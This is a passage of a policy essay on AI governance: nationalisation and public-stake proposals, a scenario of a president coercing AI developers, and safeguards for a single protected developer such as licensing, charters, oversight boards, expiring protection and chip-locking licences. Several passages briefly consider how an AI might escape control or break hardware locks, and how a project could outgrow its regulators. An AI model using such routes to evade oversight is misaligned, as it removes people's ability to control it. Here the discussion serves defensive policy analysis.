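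President Trump was friendly to the idea, saying that he and Sanders had certain economic views "that aren't that far apart", according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*. The proposal still has support after the midterm elections. The Business Times reports that Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in November, supports a 50% public stake.

Sanders wants to take power away from a handful of billionaires, but his plan could concentrate it in the president's hands. The country would still have seven developers, but the government would have half the votes in each. A president who controlled those votes could block a decision at any of them and, with the support of one private shareholder, might be able to impose one. The companies would then be much less independent of one another than they looked.

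The public could share in the profits without this effect. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes proposals for non-voting public shares, and for golden shares that would let a government veto decisions only when public safety was at risk.

In their August essay, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders instead propose turning OpenAI and Anthropic into government agencies if investors give up on them. Congress would oversee the companies' research as it oversees research at the national laboratories, and public bodies would run their data centres like electricity or water utilities. Schneier and Sanders argue that democratic oversight could make the models more transparent and responsive to the public. Their plan would also bring pay into line with the civil service, which could drive away the researchers who make a failed developer worth rescuing.

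In June, Schneier and Sanders (2026) objected in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* that public ownership under the senator's plan would entangle company profits with the public interest. A government that relied on its AI shares to pay for health care would lose money whenever it imposed an expensive safety rule. Schneier and Sanders suspect that companies are willing to give up shares because they expect more valuable favours in return. The two writers would rather tax the energy that AI uses and build public models alongside private ones.

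Tech Policy Press similarly warns that public ownership could become another way for a company to buy protection from competition law. If the company is heading towards an enormous valuation, giving up a small part of its equity may cost less than an antitrust suit or a break-up.

Others on the left doubt that state ownership means public control. Meyerson (2026) notes that Trump has already made deals for stakes in U.S. Steel, Intel, Westinghouse and roughly 15 other companies, though some are unfinished. He recalls the socialist Michael Harrington saying that "any idiot can nationalize a company" and that the hard part is to socialise it. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) goes further, arguing that the technology itself cheapens labour and concentrates power, whoever owns it. Jacobin also published the opposite view in *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing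 AI* (2026), which argues that the case for taking a majority stake is stronger than most people realise.

The free-market Cato Institute (2026) opposes both Sanders's plan and Trump's. It thinks Sanders wants redistribution and Trump wants deals, but that either plan could turn AI policy into a means of state control. It also believes Sanders's plan raises the more obvious legal problems.

### The same order to one developer and to four

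Suppose a president loses an election and refuses to leave office. He secretly orders a developer to supply a version of its best model that obeys only him, so that he can use it to identify the officials and organisers who are resisting him and cut off their phones and bank accounts. Suppose also that each developer has a 70% chance of refusing.

If there is only one developer, someone who wants the model has a 30% chance of getting it. If there are four developers and they decide independently, his chances depend on how many of them he needs.

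| Developers he needs, out of four | Chance that enough of them obey |
|---|---|
| One | 76% |
| Two | 35% |
| Three | 8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Competition therefore makes his task easier if he needs only one developer's help, because he can keep asking until one agrees, but much harder if the developers that refuse can defeat the one that obeys. They might warn Congress and the states, or use their own AI to keep his opponents' phones and accounts working.

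The developers might not decide independently. The president could threaten all four with the same penalties, and each might fear that a rival would obey and take its contracts. A public refusal by one could also encourage the others to refuse.

If there is only one developer, a refusal by its managers or staff matters more because a political leader who wants their help has nobody else to ask. But if the government controls the project, he can replace the managers. Two replacements, each with the same 70% chance of refusing, would raise his chance of success from 30% to 66%. He could not replace the managers of four private companies so easily. Their employees could also resign and warn a competitor, which would have the expertise to understand the warning and a reason to publicise it.

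The courts would probably be too slow in either case. Anthropic waited almost six months for a ruling on one of the Pentagon's designations. A president who had already defied an election might also ignore a judge. Employees could do little if AI had taken over most of their work. And if the president had a copy of the weights and enough chips to run it, he would not need any developer's consent.

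## Can a protected developer be kept within limits?

A government that protected one developer could attach conditions. It might control the developer's prices, restrict it to part of the work, require it to share its models, or set an end date for the protection. Each condition deals with a different abuse, and each needs somebody outside the developer to check compliance.

### A regulated utility

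American states commonly let one company deliver a town's electricity, as long as it serves everyone at prices a commission approves. An AI commission could likewise make the protected developer sell its models to any lawful customer on published terms. The developer then couldn't overcharge customers or cut off a newspaper that had criticised it.

Commissions usually set prices so that revenue covers running costs plus a return on the money invested. A developer with $100 billion of data centres, running costs of $30 billion a year and an allowed return of 8% could collect $38 billion a year. If its investors would accept 6%, every unnecessary $10 billion data centre earns them $200 million a year more than they require. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described this incentive to overbuild in 1962. An AI developer that overbuilt would also have spare compute for projects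 that no customer had asked for.

AI costs may also fall too fast for ordinary price reviews. If better methods cut the compute needed for a job to a third each year, a job that costs $9 today will cost $3 in a year. At a fixed price of $10, the profit would grow from $1 to $7 before the next annual review.

The developer could avoid the duty to serve by classing its best model as an unfinished experiment and using it only internally. It could also turn away unwelcome customers by calling them dangerous, since any sensible duty to serve would have a safety exception. Regulation failed to prevent similar exclusion by AT&T, which kept other companies' telephones off its network for decades.

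### A project that only does the basic training

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, when it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Developers then adapt it in post-training, for instance to follow instructions or write software. A government could limit the project to pre-training and safety testing, and let five or more private companies adapt and sell the models.

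The project would then have little influence over how people used AI, and the companies would compete for customers but not race domestically at the pre-training stage. Inspectors inside the project would have to make sure it did nothing else. They would also have to control what it charged the companies, because a monopolist that sells only to wholesalers can still overcharge the public through them.

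Post-training has become much more important. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, as for pre-training. If post-training keeps growing, the companies that adapt the models will be frontier developers themselves and could start racing again. The project would also need some adapted models for its research and safety tests, which would give it a good excuse to keep the country's most capable AI researchers to itself.

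### Selling rivals a slightly weaker model

To prevent a permanent lead, Forethought suggests making the leading developer sell the weights of models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute. If the number of chips grows 3.3-fold a year and better methods triple what each chip can do, effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so rivals would start roughly a year behind.

If AI began to speed up its own development, a rule based on compute would keep rivals closer to the leader than one based on dates. If effective compute grew a hundredfold a year, for example, a right to buy year-old models would leave rivals with a hundredth of the leader's effective compute. Under the one-tenth rule, they would get models about six months old.

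An agency would have to inspect the records of every large training run to enforce this. The agency would still depend on the developer's own measurements, because effective compute includes the value of secret methods. A developer that understated its newest model's effective compute could get away with selling a weaker one. Rivals would probably notice if the weights they bought were far worse than the leader's public products, but they couldn't compare them with a model the leader never released. The sales would also increase the number of places from which powerful weights could be stolen.

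### Jayapal's charter framework

A rival with good model weights still needs chips, and the company that supplies them may own a competing model. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, wants to separate the chip-supply and model businesses. On 1 October 2026 she published a framework for a National AI Charter Act, which would require every AI company to hold a federal charter to do business in the United States. Her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) describes the framework as combining bank charters with the testing the government requires for nuclear materials and dangerous weapons.

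Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) gives the main conditions:

- A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. An AI company also couldn't run a search engine or social network, or own businesses in sectors such as retail and banking.
- Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more. A new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller ones. All would need approval again every ten years.
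- High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.
- Every board would have a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate.
- Executives would certify each quarter, under penalty of perjury, that the company was safe and complied with its charter.

The separation is meant to stop chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them. When asked, Jayapal said Amazon Web Services would have to sell either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems, according to *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026). Google would presumably have to give up even more, because it designs chips, rents out computing, trains models and runs a search engine. Jayapal argues in The Capitol Forum's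 *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026) that breaking Big Tech's hold would let "alternative responsible AI models" emerge.

The framework doesn't define "AI company", so nobody can yet tell which businesses would have to split. It bans exclusive bundling deals and shareholdings between the separated companies. But a cloud company could promise 90% of its chips to one developer for ten years, and both could claim the contract was not exclusive.

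The new authority and the state attorneys general would enforce the conditions. The harshest penalty would be loss of the charter, which Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* likens to a corporate death penalty. Officials could credibly threaten to revoke the charter of one developer out of seven, but they could hardly do so if there were only one developer.

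Jayapal wants more developers, but her system could also produce a champion. If Congress approved one large developer and refused the others, it would create a legally protected monopoly without passing an antitrust exemption.

The framework is not yet a bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November. President Trump opposes legal restrictions on the industry, and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. An override would therefore need many Republican votes even if every Democrat backed the framework.

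### Protection that expires

An end date guards against protection lasting longer than it is needed. The protection expires unless Congress votes to renew it, so nobody has to sue or prove an abuse to end it.

Congress could put an expiry date on an antitrust exemption. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June 2026, would set one for developers' protection from state AI laws. The draft would stop states from regulating how developers build models, though states could still regulate how people use them (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*). The ban on state rules would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

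The protected company's obvious response to an expiry date is to lobby for renewal, and renewal can become routine, as it has with the Defense Production Act. Expiry also can't bring back competitors that merged years earlier, so the return of antitrust law would mostly affect the project's later conduct.

Congress could prepare for this by making the project keep the merged companies as separate units, as AT&T's local telephone companies were, though that would give up some of the savings from merging. It could also require the project to license its methods to approved American competitors when the protection ended. The project would then lose exclusive use of its methods if it failed to persuade Congress to extend the protection, and newcomers could build on those methods.

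### Safeguards inside a government project

Besides the powers to pause and dissent described earlier, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes a civilian board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress. The board would vote before pre-training, before post-training, before the project used a model internally, and before it gave a model access to more systems or data. Each time, a supermajority would have to accept the technical team's safety case.

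The paper's model for the AI board is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The nuclear board can only make recommendations, whereas the AI board's decisions would be binding. With five members and a two-thirds rule, approval would take four votes, so three members from the president's party could not grant it alone.

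A president could get around the board by dismissing members who disagreed with him. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump keep two dismissed members of other independent agencies out of office while they challenged their removal. Congress could require the project to stop whenever the board has too few members to vote, but a president might ignore that requirement.

The paper also proposes a reporting system to keep bad news from stopping with managers. Technical teams would report every quarter, whenever effective compute grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability listed as dangerous. The reports would go to the board, a specialised audit team (perhaps under its own inspector general), and a separate group that only estimated the risk. Another division would track China's progress independently of the developers, who might exaggerate the Chinese threat to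 justify going faster. This division would also plan for emergencies, including an attempt by insiders to seize power.

Another safeguard is a hard limit on how much AI may speed up the project's research. If AI made development 30 times as fast, according to the paper, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review it. A review team of 100 would have to grow to 3,000, or approve work it had not properly checked.

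These measures are better suited to preventing accidents than to preventing abuse of power, which the paper mostly leaves aside. It would limit the board to technical safety so that the board didn't become too powerful. The board could therefore reject a model that might escape control, but it would have no say if the president wanted to use a reliable one against his opponents.

### Research consortia in Japan and the United States

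Companies can also avoid duplicating research without merging. In the mid-1970s, Japan's trade ministry feared that IBM's next computers would use much better chips than Japanese companies could make, so it brought five competitors into a four-year research association. After Japanese companies had taken much of the memory chip market, the United States copied the idea in 1987 by founding Sematech.

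| | Japan's chip-technology project | Sematech |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1976 to 1980 | From 1987, with federal money until 1996 |
| Members | Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba | 14 American companies at first, including IBM, Intel and Texas Instruments |
| Budget | About ¥70 billion in total, roughly 40% of it public | About $200 million a year, half of it public |
| Main shared work | Equipment and basic techniques for making chips | At first manufacturing methods, later help for equipment suppliers |

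The Japanese project put about 100 researchers from the five companies in one laboratory, but the companies spent most of the money in their own laboratories. The joint laboratory worked on problems they all had, such as how to print finer patterns on chips. It produced about 1,000 patents, and by 1986 Japanese companies were selling more chips than American ones. The project probably helped, but it is hard to say how much because the companies were also investing heavily on their own.

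Sematech's members had planned to develop manufacturing methods together at a factory in Austin, Texas, but they were reluctant to share their best ones, and the consortium soon turned to improving the machines they all bought from American suppliers. Three members left in the early 1990s, and smaller chip makers complained that the consortium mainly served the large ones. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) puts Congress's spending on the effort to catch up with Japan at nearly $1 billion. Sematech itself decided to give up federal money after 1996.

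American companies regained the lead in chip sales in 1993. A stronger yen, new competition from South Korea and Intel's success with processors all helped, so the recovery wasn't all due to Sematech. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that Sematech had led its members to cut their own research spending by roughly $300 million a year. They thought this was most likely because members were duplicating less of each other's work. Reducing duplication is one of the main savings expected from a single AI project, and Sematech's members achieved it while still competing for customers.

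AI developers would probably be just as unwilling to share their best training methods. They have more to gain from joint research into how models work and how to secure them. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe the laboratories' current work on this as disjointed. They also cite an estimate that private companies invest about $23,000 in AI for every dollar that goes to the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power. A consortium could improve on this without controlling any frontier models.

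### Several developers under common rules

Common safety rules could deal with racing while leaving the developers separate. The FRONTIER Act, which came out of the June draft and reached the House on 23 July, would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent checks. Saxena reported in September that the bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November.

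According to a summary of the June draft from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, a federal centre for AI standards would license auditors and could withdraw their licences if they lost their independence. Fines could reach $1 million a day, and federal and state attorneys general could ask a court to stop a violation. The rules would apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A year of maximum fines would cost a company at that threshold 73% of its revenue, but would cost a company with $50 billion in revenue less than 1%, so injunctions would matter more than fines for the largest developers.

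A second bill would give officials a faster remedy. It would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

A model that a developer uses only internally is the hardest to police, and it could defeat nearly all of these arrangements. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest using another part of the Defense Production Act, section 705, to survey developers every quarter about their most capable models, including unreleased ones. A developer could still lie, but it would have to lie directly to the government, and its employees would know.

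Rules for companies don't restrain the government. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* warns that the executive branch will ignore any new framework if it keeps the export-control power it used against Anthropic's models in June. That problem would be worse with a single project, because one letter from the executive branch could then disable every frontier model in the country.

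### Would the rules still hold once the project was strong?

The central objection to all these controls is that Congress would write them while the project was weak but have to enforce them after it had become strong. At the start, the project would need money from Congress, chips from Nvidia and researchers willing to stay. If its AI later made some of these unnecessary, a regulator would have less to threaten it with. Forethought's paper on AGI and world government describes a future in which the first project to build AGI might hand power back to others, but "that would be the project's choice".

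If four developers have similar models, they limit one another even without this kind of enforcement. Each can offer a better price, expose a rival's fault or hire a rival's unhappy employee without anyone's permission.

The best reply is that competition may not keep a developer within limits either. Recursive self-improvement could let one private developer leave its rivals behind, and the country would then have an unchecked developer that nobody had prepared for. Anyone who expects this needs limits that are in place before the developer becomes powerful and that it can't remove on its own.

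One way to keep a protected developer within limits is to build the limits into its chips. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* describes a RAND proposal under which a chip would work only if it held a current licence. If an independent body issued 30-day licences, a project that broke its rules would have at most a month before its computers stopped. RAND thinks this technology could take several years to develop and introduce. According to another proposal, convincing prototypes of a more flexible version would take about 18 months.

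Older chips would still have no locks. If every new chip had one from some date, and total computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year, unlocked chips would provide about 30% of the total after one year and 9% after two. But that 9% would equal all the computing power that existed when the locks were introduced. A project with the chips in its own buildings and an AI that was very good at finding flaws might also break the locks.

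Congress could also require two people from different agencies to approve any change to whose orders the AI obeyed, much as American nuclear missile crews need two officers to launch. If each person independently had a 70% chance of refusing an illegal order, the chance that both would obey would be 9%, compared with 30% for one person. The rule would fail if a president could choose both people, or if the project could make the change without them.

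Dividing authority between countries would make it harder for one leader to choose everyone. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively proposes a version of the single project owned mainly by nine founding countries. Half the computing would be outside the United States, leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres, and each country would hold only part of the encrypted model weights. The arrangement would be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

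The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or which values to give it, would need two-thirds. The other eight founders would have 15% between them, so the United States would need nearly all of them, or support from countries that joined later. Forethought admits that the United States might not accept foreign kill switches, and suggests instead that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. Splitting the weights also gives only limited protection, because the project has to reassemble a model to run it, and someone who controlled a data centre might copy it then.

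Physical limits and divided control are a good answer to the objection that rules don't enforce themselves. But they would have to be ready before the AI became powerful enough to defeat them, and the most useful chip locks don't exist yet. They also don't require a merger. A government could license the chips of seven developers in the same way, and if the locks failed, each developer would still have rivals.
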